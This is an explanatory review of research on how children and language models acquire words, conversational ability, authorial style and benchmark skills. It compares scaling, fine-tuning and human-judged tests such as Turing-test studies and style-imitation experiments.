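Children learn their first words slowly, then speed up, often so sharply that psychologists call it the vocabulary spurt. One explanation is that a child learns a word after hearing it enough times, and harder words need more hearings. Many words are of middling difficulty, so the child learns them at around the same time. This can produce a spurt even if the child's ability to learn stays the same, so the spurt alone doesn't show that children become better learners.

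Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested whether the drops get bigger. He used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model gives the probability P that a child says a given word:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ

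θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H

Here δ is the word's difficulty and θ is the child's ability at age t in months. The child's learning efficiency at 18 months is ξ, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which stays constant. The exponent κ (kappa) sets how fast ability grows with age. If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word rise in proportion to age. As long as children hear speech at a steady rate, the odds then also rise in proportion to the speech heard, so each hour of speech adds the same amount. If κ is above 1, later hours add more.

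If a child has a 3% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is 4% when κ is 1 and 49% when κ is 12.

Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five sets of checklists he used, and estimated that it was above 1 for 99.5% of children. When he fixed κ at 1, the model fitted far worse and predicted that children would learn the checklist words between the ages of 5 months and 21 years, when they had actually learned them between 8 and 36 months. He also tried predicting a later checklist from earlier ones for 371 Norwegian children. Given five earlier checklists, a model that allowed acceleration did better than one without it in 92% of cases. The model couldn't reliably estimate how fast any particular child was accelerating.

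### Language models on the same scale

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Following Chang and Bergen's method, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each checklist word, then converted the curve's steepness into the units of κ. The values were around 1, both across checkpoints within a run and across 180 separate models trained on different amounts of text, starting at half a million words.

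Children learn individual words more suddenly than models do. At a κ of 1, getting 90% of the way to learning a word takes 81 times as much text as getting 10% of the way. At a κ of 12, it takes 44% more, which for a child is the difference between 18 and 26 months.

He also compared whole vocabularies. The models' average loss on the checklist words closely followed the usual scaling law, with β at about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the loss that more text could still remove. Any learner that follows this law has "constant proportional returns", meaning that each doubling removes the same fraction of that loss. The finding is that small models trained on speech to children follow the law, while a child's proportional return rises with experience and passes 1, the most that S-shaped learning curves could produce without acceleration.

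Children probably speed up because their memory improves and they recognize words faster, which leaves them more time to take in the rest of the sentence. They also use the language they already know. A child who understands every word but one in "the ibex is eating grass" can work out that an ibex is an animal. Changes in what children hear are a less likely cause, because recordings show that they hear speech at about the same rate throughout these years, and parents don't usually tailor their language closely to a child's level.

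A language model's training procedure, by contrast, doesn't mature. (One theory of scaling laws treats learning as acquiring many separate skills, which would also give constant returns.) Models can learn to learn in one sense, by picking up a new word or task from examples in the prompt. But that ability usually takes far more text to develop than these models had, and Choshen and colleagues describe it as hard to produce at BabyLM's scale.

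### How far to trust the comparison

The large gap between 1 and 12 is probably real. When Frank applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's checklists, two of the English data sets still gave typical values of about 8 and 10. Leaving out the easiest or hardest words made little difference.

The meaning of this gap is less certain because children and models were measured differently. The checklists record which words parents report their children saying. A child may understand "spaghetti" for months before they can pronounce it, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak. The models were tested on how well they predicted a word in context, which doesn't depend on pronunciation.

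Age and experience also rise together. The model uses age, which Frank converts into words heard by assuming a constant rate. If children's brains improved with age regardless of how much speech they heard, the data would still appear to show increasing returns from each word. Separating the two effects would require changing what some children hear, but the study relies on statistical fits to existing records. Frank acknowledges this and calls for direct tests of the mechanism.

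The results also don't cover current chatbots. A κ of 1 describes small models trained from scratch on at most 24 million words. A model already trained on trillions of tokens may learn a new word from far fewer examples, but nobody has measured κ for such a model.

### Which abilities need more text

Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text, so the models' abilities can be compared directly. The table gives the scores of the best model they report for each amount of text.

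| Test | Ability | Score from guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| COMPS | Properties of things and categories | 50% | 52.6% | 60.7% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a word from a whole passage | near 0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

In LAMBADA, an answer counts as correct if the missing word is among the model's five most probable choices. With 10 million words of training text, the models had made about two thirds of their eventual progress in grammar, but only about a quarter on the other two tests. Part of the later gain comes from model size, since the best model trained on 100 million words had 1.2 billion parameters and the best trained on 10 million had 29 million. But a larger model wouldn't have helped with the smaller text. Beyond a certain size, scores on BLiMP and LAMBADA fell while the loss on the training text kept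 improving, because the models were fitting the particular sentences they had read.

Models need the least text to learn common grammar, and they learn much of it from 10 million words. Learning facts about the world and how to use a long passage takes at least ten times as much text, and performance on both shows no sign of leveling off at 100 million words. Models hardly improve on rare constructions over this range, and learning from examples in a prompt seems to require even more text.

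The late abilities are also the hardest to predict. When Feng and colleagues trained models on family transcripts, EWoK scores stayed at 50%, the level of guessing, however much text they added. When they trained the same kinds of model on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and adults, EWoK scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The invented conversations were probably also richer in content, so quantity may not be the only reason. A forecaster who had only the family models could not have told whether the ability was about to improve or never would.

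## When a model becomes able to hold a conversation

A model can write correct sentences and still be useless to talk to. Holding a conversation takes several abilities, which researchers try to test separately:

- fluency, which means writing text that reads as if a native speaker wrote it, whether or not it is true
- turn-taking, which means replying to the other person and acknowledging what they said
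- recognizing intent, such as seeing that "Do you know the time?" is a request to be told it
- tracking reference, such as knowing what "it" or "the second one" stands for
- consistency, which means keeping the same facts and personality from one reply to the next

### Why a fluent model may not answer

In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models questions from three collections of conversations. One user had asked for a short essay on Buzz Aldrin's experience on the moon. The 6.9-billion-parameter base model produced something like the text of an essay-selling website, beginning with ".com.au" and promising that a Buzz Aldrin essay "will help your child in school". When another user asked how governments control inflation, the model wrote a different question about currencies and commodities and answered that instead.

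These replies are mostly fluent and are reasonable continuations of web text, so a lower loss needn't make a base model more likely to answer.

Sometimes the base model did reply but lost track of what the user had said. One user described a neighbor throwing an egg at a window, and specified that the window broke and the egg didn't. The model replied that there was no way to know whether the egg was broken.

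A developer can make an answer the most likely continuation of a prompt by starting the prompt with a sample conversation. DeepMind did this in 2021 with Gopher, which then replied as an assistant would, without being fine-tuned to do so. A base model that does not answer a question given on its own may therefore still be able to converse.

### Falling loss and early human ratings

Researchers first asked whether conversation improves as loss falls. In *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling*, Boyd, Puri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2-style models in five sizes, from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on 10.3 million Reddit conversations. The models also received earlier comments by the person they were meant to speak as. Loss on new conversations fell steadily with size. The smallest model predicted the next token as well as guessing evenly among 23 tokens would,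 and the largest as well as guessing among 13.

Paid raters then judged models of every size except the smallest. They read 375 conversations, each with two versions of the last turn, and decided which version seemed human, matched the speaker's earlier comments, was interesting and grammatical, and fitted the conversation. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

Raters preferred the model's reply to the real one for its grammar and content 31% of the time with a 355-million-parameter model and 42% of the time with a larger one, when both had access to the speaker's earlier comments. The paper's abstract reports the gain from size as a rise from 29% to 42%, but the 29% comes from a 355-million-parameter model without that access, so the comparison also includes the effect of access.

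Raters also preferred the real replies more often when the model was larger. For grammar and content, they chose the real replies 33% of the time against the 355-million-parameter model and 42% against the 8.3-billion one, because they gave fewer neutral answers in comparisons with the largest model. On seeming human, the smaller model lost to real replies 32% to 34%, and the largest lost 37% to 40%. The largest model gained on people in the other three respects by two to six percentage points.

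In twelve comparisons between models of neighboring sizes, Boyd and colleagues' larger model did better in five, worse in three and the same in four. These results are weaker than their claim that larger models nearly always beat smaller ones. The ratings were also unreliable. All three raters agreed on only about 10% of examples, and they would have agreed on 6% if they had picked among the four answers at random.

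Boyd and colleagues report that Google did find a link between the two measures in its work on Meena, a chatbot from the same year. Models with lower loss wrote replies that people found more human-like, especially within the same model family. This suggests loss can help predict how good a chatbot's replies will be. But these results can't show when the ability begins, because both teams trained their models on conversations and then measured how well they conversed.

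### Pythia before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning. They used five sizes of Pythia and three sets of 10,000 conversations (Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT). GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 on four abilities. The table shows the average ratings across the three sets, with the base model's first and the fine-tuned model's second.

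| Parameters | Turn-taking | Recognizing intent | Relating the reply to the user's words | Tracking reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.02 → 2.29 | 1.00 → 1.65 | 1.01 → 1.72 | 1.00 → 1.37 |
| 410 million | 1.24 → 5.08 | 1.09 → 4.45 | 1.13 → 3.82 | 1.10 → 3.85 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.11 → 6.36 | 1.06 → 6.37 | 1.06 → 5.56 | 1.03 → 5.72 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.79 → 6.50 | 1.65 → 6.47 | 1.52 → 5.79 | 1.39 → 6.31 |
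| 6.9 billion | 1.82 → 7.25 | 1.75 → 7.56 | 1.96 → 6.67 | 1.56 → 7.09 |

The base models scored near the bottom of the scale. Making the model 43 times larger raised its turn-taking rating by 0.8 points, while fine-tuning the largest model raised its rating by 5.4 points.

The effect of fine-tuning was also almost impossible to predict from the base models' ratings. The 160-million and 410-million base models differed by 0.22 points in turn-taking, and after fine-tuning they differed by 2.79. A developer who had fine-tuned only the smallest model would have expected far less from the next one. It is hard to tell from five model sizes whether this counts as a sudden change. The smallest model was also fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to its parameters) three times that of the next.

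Scores from two other automatic judges partly agree with these results. Themis, a model trained to rate text on a five-point scale, rated the base models between 1.00 and 1.31 for naturalness and the fine-tuned ones between 1.42 and 4.19. UniEval, an older and smaller judge, gave the largest base model 0.89 out of 1 for coherence, and fine-tuning raised this only to 0.96. UniEval's coherence score depends on how well a reply fits the prompt, and a reply can stay on topic without answering the question. A researcher who used only this score could conclude that the base model conversed nearly as well as the fine-tuned one.

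The comparison is between model sizes, so it doesn't show when during pretraining the abilities developed. (The paper gives Pythia's training text as one trillion tokens, though the usual figure is about 300 billion. All sizes were trained on the same text, so the comparison is valid either way.) Researchers could better investigate the timing by fine-tuning each of Pythia's public checkpoints on the same conversations and seeing when the ratings start to rise.

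### Four ratings that may measure one thing

The table covers four abilities, but its ratings may be closer to evidence about one. Across individual replies, GPT-4's four ratings correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.99, and Themis's at 0.83 to 0.93. Correlations between the two judges were only moderate, mostly around 0.65, so one judge's ratings of different abilities agreed more closely than the two judges' ratings did.

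Chen and colleagues mention the benign explanation that all aspects of conversation may really improve together during fine-tuning. But GPT-4 gave all four ratings in a single response, so a high rating on one question could easily have raised the others. The instructions also asked it to rate how well the reply matched the style of an "attentive, courteous and empathetic customer support agent", and a model can learn courtesy from a few thousand examples without understanding users any better.

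The researchers measured two simple properties of each reply: how repetitive it was and how many of the prompt's words it reused in order. Together, these explained 51% of the variation in turn-taking scores and 22% of the variation in scores for recognizing intent. Base models repeated themselves a lot and reused almost none of the prompt's words. After fine-tuning on Dolly, even the 160-million-parameter model reused about as many of the prompt's words as the human-written replies did.

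A reply could also rate highly without making sense. When asked whether aliens exist, the fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model replied that there are many species, "but only one is known to exist", and that the astronomer Edwin Hubble coined their name in 1908. UniEval scored this reply highly for naturalness, and it does sound like a person answering a question.

### Does fine-tuning teach conversation or bring it out?

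Many researchers believe that fine-tuning mostly activates skills a model already learned in pretraining. If so, the ability to converse develops gradually during pretraining and only looks sudden because nobody sees it until fine-tuning. Alternatively, fine-tuning itself may teach the model to converse.

The best evidence for the first view is about fluency in Norwegian. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started with a base model that had read a lot of Norwegian. They fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, which taught it to respond to requests. Then they had it write replies to Norwegian prompts, and a second model, Mistral Nemo, graded the replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. Further training made the highly graded replies more probable. The model never trained on a Norwegian reply that it hadn't written itself.

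Five native speakers preferred the trained model's Norwegian to that of its grader, Mistral Nemo, in 92% of comparisons, so the model can't have learned its fluency from the grader. Training with eight different graders gave almost the same fluency each time, although some of them wrote poor Norwegian, so the fluency must have come from pretraining.

The Pythia results fit this view too. After fine-tuning on the same conversations, the 410-million-parameter model scored 4.45 for recognizing intent and the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 7.56, which suggests that the larger model had learned more during pretraining or that it learned more from each example. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered the models' average score on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't seem to have made them generally more capable.

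But fine-tuning clearly changes what a model does, and the change follows the examples. The smallest Pythia model took turns better after fine-tuning than the largest did before it. In a second Norwegian experiment, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the base model directly on replies that software had translated from English. Native speakers preferred the Norwegian of the model trained on its own replies in 67.5% of comparisons. On an automatic fluency scale, the translation-trained model scored 86% after training on the best translations and 68% after training on the worst. A model that drew only on what it had already learned wouldn't have picked up the translations' flaws so readily.

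The Pythia experiment can't settle whether a base model is unable to converse or is able to but doesn't. The replies suggest that the base models received the user's question and little else. They had no sample conversation to follow, whereas DeepMind gave Gopher one. If a well-prompted base model matched its fine-tuned version, pretraining must have taught it nearly everything it needs to converse. If it still scored near 1, fine-tuning would account for more of the ability. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning beat examples in the prompt, but the models in that study had already been fine-tuned for conversation.

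Most likely, pretraining supplies the fluency and much of the understanding, and fine-tuning teaches the model to answer and how to do so. The Norwegian model needed only 1,000 conversations in another language to start responding to requests. A base model's poor score is therefore weak evidence about what it will do after a little more training, which is also a problem for tests of dangerous abilities.

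### Passing for human

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. Unlike ratings of a single reply, it can reveal whether a model contradicts something it said five minutes earlier. In the version that Jones and Bergen ran at UC San Diego, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a model at the same time, then decides which is the person. If judges can't tell the difference, they pick the model about half the time.

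Interia's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga* reports that Jones and Bergen released their Turing test results in 2025 and that the journal PNAS published them in May 2026. After five minutes of conversation, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, far more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance.

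Both models had a "persona prompt" with instructions to play a particular kind of person with a particular writing style. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Bergen explains there that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew. In PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, he adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

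GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, won 21%, which is 52 percentage points below GPT-4.5's 73%. The persona prompt accounts for 37 of those points, since GPT-4.5 won 36% without it. The prompt changes no parameters, so the gap doesn't show that the ability appeared suddenly between the two versions.

The test also measures something narrower than the ability to hold a conversation. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23% of its games, slightly more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is much better to talk to, but it did worse on the test because judges could tell it was an AI.

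Jones and Bergen later recruited 205 new participants and extended the games to 15 minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* reports that GPT-5 won 59.3% of the time, marginally above chance. Because both the length and the model changed, the cause of the drop from GPT-4.5's 73% is unclear. Longer games may give judges more chances to detect a model, or GPT-5 may be worse at imitating a person.

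Newer studies have run the test in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran it in Finnish, which its authors expected to be harder for a model. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The paper counts this as a pass, but 36 games are too few to show that the judges were only guessing. Judges who could pick out the model 60% of the time would fairly often produce a similar result.

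People are better at telling models from humans when they can read messages from more than one writer or hear a voice. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read online discussions among several users and identified the human discussion 61% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, participants were right 73% of the time. A model that passes in typed conversation may still fail in other kinds of conversation.

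*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model has to convince people that it is a particular person they know. The team built a system to imitate one author, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against friends pretending to be the author, it won 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the system might be as convincing as a friend, or noticeably better or worse.

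### Can models do the judging?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a developer who wanted to test conversation at every checkpoint would need automatic judges, but models have done badly as judges in Turing tests. On the spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?*, nine models averaged 45% accuracy, the best reached 63%, and several labeled nearly everything human.

Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that researchers at Université Paris Cité found the same bias in written conversation. Seven models from around mid-2025 could each ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. They correctly identified people in 123 of 140 tests. They recognized a model in three of 49 tests when it had only a minimal instruction to act human, and never when it had a detailed persona.

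A model that judges only fluency can do much better. Samuel and colleagues trained one to choose the more fluent of two Norwegian texts. The training pairs matched language learners' sentences with corrections, and original sentences with clumsy translations. When native speakers had a clear preference between two replies, the model chose the same reply 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than the individual speakers did. A developer can use it to check whether a chatbot's Norwegian is getting worse, but not whether the chatbot has understood the question.

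## How models learn to write in a given style

Two people can describe the same event in equally fluent English and still sound different. Part of the difference is countable. Writers vary in how often they use function words (small grammatical words such as "of", "but" and "which"), how long their sentences are, how they punctuate, and which words they choose when several would do. Style is also what lets a reader recognize a favorite novelist from one paragraph, and that is harder to break down into counts. Researchers therefore test imitations in two ways. They run programs that identify authors, and they ask readers to compare texts without telling them who or what wrote each one. (Boyd and colleagues' raters did something similar when they judged whether a reply matched a speaker's earlier comments.)

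### Tolstoy, one character at a time

In an early demonstration, described in the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained a recurrent network on an English translation of *War and Peace* and generated a sample every 100 training steps. Transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks. The network's tokens were single characters. Karpathy's data page, *char-rnn*, lists the novel at 3.3 megabytes, or about 3.3 million characters, which is tiny for a training text by current standards.

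| Training step | What was new in the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Clumps of letters with spaces between them | tyntd-iafhatawiaoihrdemot lytdws |
| 300 | Quotation marks and periods | "Tmont thithey" |
| 500 | The shortest common words | we counter. He stutn co des. |
| 700 | More English-like text, and a Russian-sounding name | the hall for Prince Velzonski's |
| 1,200 | Longer words, exclamation marks | "Kite vouch!" he repeated by her door. |
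| 2,000 | Mostly correct spelling, and Tolstoy's characters | "Why do what that day," replied Natasha |

By step 2,000, a reader could guess which novel the network had trained on but could not make sense of the sentences it wrote. Karpathy observed that themes spanning several words began to appear long after spelling did. Chang and colleagues later measured a similar progression in a transformer.

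The samples illustrate how the network's writing changed but don't measure the change. They come from one run, and a habit that seems to appear between steps 700 and 1,200 may have been developing steadily the whole time. They also show the effect of training longer on the same novel rather than adding more text. If Karpathy used the batch size he gives for another text in the post, the network had gone through the novel about six times by step 2,000.

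### Imitating ordinary people from a few samples

Karpathy judged his samples by eye. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, used programs to judge imitations of 400 ordinary writers: 50 journalists, 150 people writing work emails, 100 forum users and 100 bloggers. They used four tests:

- Authorship attribution picks the likeliest authors of a text from a list. An imitation passes if the target author is among the top five.
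- Authorship verification takes two texts and decides whether the same person wrote both. Here it compared each imitation with the text it was meant to reproduce.
- A style profile records an author's usual vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. An imitation passes if it is closer to the target's profile than to anyone else's.
- An AI detector, GPTZero, estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text.

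The programs did well on the authors' own texts. Depending on the kind of writing, attribution was correct for 80% to 96% of texts, verification for 88% to 91%, and the style profile for 69% to 82%. GPTZero classified at least 99% of them as human-written.

The researchers then gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a summary of a text and five samples of the author's other writing, and asked them to write the full text in the author's style. For comparison, they gave four of the models only the summary. The table shows how often imitations by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed without samples, then with them.

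| Kind of writing | Attribution | Verification | Taken for human by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% → 92% | 94% → 97% | 0% → 20% |
| Email | 29% → 60% | 86% → 96% | 2% → 54% |
| Forum posts | 19% → 36% | 53% → 66% | 1% → 21% |
| Blogs | 20% → 44% | 10% → 21% | 1% → 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The news result says little about imitation, though. The model passed attribution 88% of the time without seeing a word by the journalist, probably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary gives the subject away. The gain from the samples is a fairer measure of imitation, and on attribution it was 4 points for news and 25 for blogs. (News had little room to improve.)

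Whether the models failed at imitating blogs also depends on the test. In a follow-up with three of the models, the style profile matched 83% of the blog imitations to the right blogger, about as often as it matched the bloggers' own posts. Verification accepted only 19% of the same imitations. Both results can be true because a text can be closer to one blogger's style than to the other 99 bloggers' styles and still not be close enough to pass as that blogger's work.

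In the follow-up, varying the number of samples from two to ten also made very little difference to any of the four tests. Choosing samples on the same subject as the target text lowered attribution, from 69% to 36% for emails. The researchers suggest that samples on a single subject show too little of an author's range.

These models are old, so the study doesn't show that current ones would do as badly. It also left out fine-tuning, because most people don't have enough of their own writing for it. More text may well help, since the system that Wellyanto and colleagues built from ten years of one author's messages came much closer to fooling that author's friends.

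### Imitating famous authors, before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how much fine-tuning helps. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

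The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author in the study. They cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained that author's copy to write the excerpts from the descriptions. They left out the original passages that the human writers had worked from.

Readers then saw two unlabeled imitations, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a real passage by the author and chose the imitation closer to its style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates. The table gives the odds ratios, where values above 1 favor the AI, and how often readers chose the AI. The percentages for the fine-tuned models come from the paper, and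 those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Expert | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human. These odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts preferred the AI's style by nearly three to one.

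Even so, the reversal among experts is large, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same one in an experiment with trained writers. The general readers' results are harder to interpret because those readers agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.26, while the experts' was between 0.41 and 0.67.

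The prompted and fine-tuned results differ in more than the training. The prompted results pool three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The fine-tuned copies also had an advantage over the human writers because they learned from the complete works, while the writers worked from 20 excerpts. These differences probably don't explain a 45-point swing in the experts' judgments of style, but they make its exact size uncertain.

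Fine-tuning may have worked mainly by removing chatbot habits. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less likely experts were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. GPT-4o had probably read some of these authors during pretraining, and its conversational fine-tuning may have led it to write in a generic style despite that knowledge. If so, fine-tuning on the novels mostly brought out what the model had already learned, as fine-tuning for conversation may also do.

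Someone who had tested GPT-4o only with prompts would have concluded that it couldn't produce writing that experts rate as highly as the work of trained writers. Fine-tuning a copy of the model and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81 per author.

The findings of Chakrabarty and colleagues conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers whether a model imitated an author better than another person did. Wang and colleagues set a harder standard, using authorship programs to test whether the model's text could pass as the author's own.

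### Did more of an author's text help?

The 30 authors' complete works differ greatly in length, so Chakrabarty and colleagues could check whether copies of the model trained on more text did better. They found no relationship between the amount of text and the gain from fine-tuning, with a correlation of less than 0.1 for both style and quality.

This is only weak evidence that the amount of text doesn't matter. Each fine-tuned copy wrote only one passage, so a lucky or unlucky passage could decide an author's result. Some authors are also easier to imitate than others, whatever the length of their work. The reported costs imply that even the smallest training run used nearly a million tokens, and the largest about 11 million. If a model needs only 50,000 tokens to pick up a novelist's style, all 30 copies were trained on far more than that.

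### Models trained only on old texts

A model trained on modern text tends to slip into modern phrasing when asked to write like a Victorian. Some researchers avoid this by training a model from scratch on text from a single period. This also lets them see how much text and how large a model it takes to learn that period's style.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes one such model, GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. It reproduced the style of the period much better than a present-day model did, but made less sense than GPT-4o. In one sample, it continued a passage on photography in the confident tone of an old manual, included a page reference, and advised that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least".

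*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) compared the style of models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, all trained on the same 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines. Polish printers of the time spelled words such as "commission" either "komisya" or "komisja", and only the second spelling survived. A program can count these spellings, which gave Kocur a measure of style. The later spelling appeared in 33% of such words in real period text kept out of training, compared with 31% for the 107-million-parameter model and 27% for the 349-million-parameter one. Neither model's figure differed reliably from that of the real text.

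Two modern Polish models used the later spelling at least 96% of the time, even under a heading for a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling. After four real passages with only the old spelling, the larger model's use of the later spelling fell to 45% and the smaller one's to 77%. For Kocur's two models, it fell to 3% or less. Examples in the prompt can therefore change a model's style greatly, but here they worked much better on models trained on the old spelling.

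The two models spelled equally well, but the larger one was more coherent. Both wrote grammatical period Polish. The 107-million-parameter model's scene became incoherent within four lines, and a count turned into a mayor. The 349-million-parameter model kept the scene coherent and made smaller mistakes, such as having a servant enter before knocking. This fits Karpathy's samples, in which Tolstoy's punctuation and names appeared before the text made sense. The evidence from the Polish models is thin, however, because it rests on Kocur's own reading of a few samples.

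Comparing different projects may not show the effect of more text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several period models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage and guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Period | Parameters | Training text | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion tokens | 28.2% |
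| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | about 90 gigabytes | 25.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 49.8% |

Willison (2026) gives the amount of training text for Mr. Chatterbox. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* gives it for TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's hobby project, and reports that the model's samples were not consistently coherent. TimeCapsuleLLM scored lower than Mr. Chatterbox, even though its 90 gigabytes of text is probably around 20 billion tokens, several times what Mr. Chatterbox had. The two largest models scored highest, but they also had the most text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more text. The passages in HellaSwag are also modern, which puts all these models at a disadvantage. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion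 parameters and was trained on modern text, scored 48.8%.

### The missing curve

None of these studies could have shown a sudden rise in a model's ability to write in a given style as it trains on more text, because none measured that ability at increasing amounts of training text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a large difference between prompting and fine-tuning, but nobody tested the copies partway through fine-tuning, so the change could have been gradual or sudden.

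Kocur came closest to having such a curve. He saved checkpoints after each model's first pass through the text, then near the end of the second pass and at its end. The second pass lowered the largest model's loss from 2.79 to 2.67. Moving from the middle size to the largest lowered loss about twice as much. But he reports only loss for the earlier checkpoints. They are public, so anyone could generate text with them and count the spellings. However, even the earliest had been trained on 6.7 billion tokens, and the spelling may have stopped changing long before that.

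Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens of a single novelist's work and show the results to readers who aren't told the source of each passage. Each copy would have to write many passages, because if it wrote only one, an unusually good passage could look like a sudden jump in ability.

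## Sudden jumps on benchmarks, and the dispute over whether measurement creates them

The best-known evidence that abilities appear suddenly comes from benchmarks comparing finished models of different sizes. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, but researchers still disagree about what the results mean. The dispute matters to any developer whose models have all failed a test and who wants to know whether the next one will fail too.

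### Results from models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues gathered scores for several families of models and plotted them against training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many of the tests came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by outside researchers. In most cases the prompt included a few solved examples.

One BIG-bench test covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Scores for GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's scores began to rise at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. The table shows the scale at which several abilities begin to appear, according to Wei and colleagues.

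| Test | Family | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

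These are the points where models began to do better than guessing, which a model can do while still getting most answers wrong. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit additions right. But the largest Gopher beat guessing on TruthfulQA by more than 20 percentage points, while the smaller Gophers did not beat it at all.

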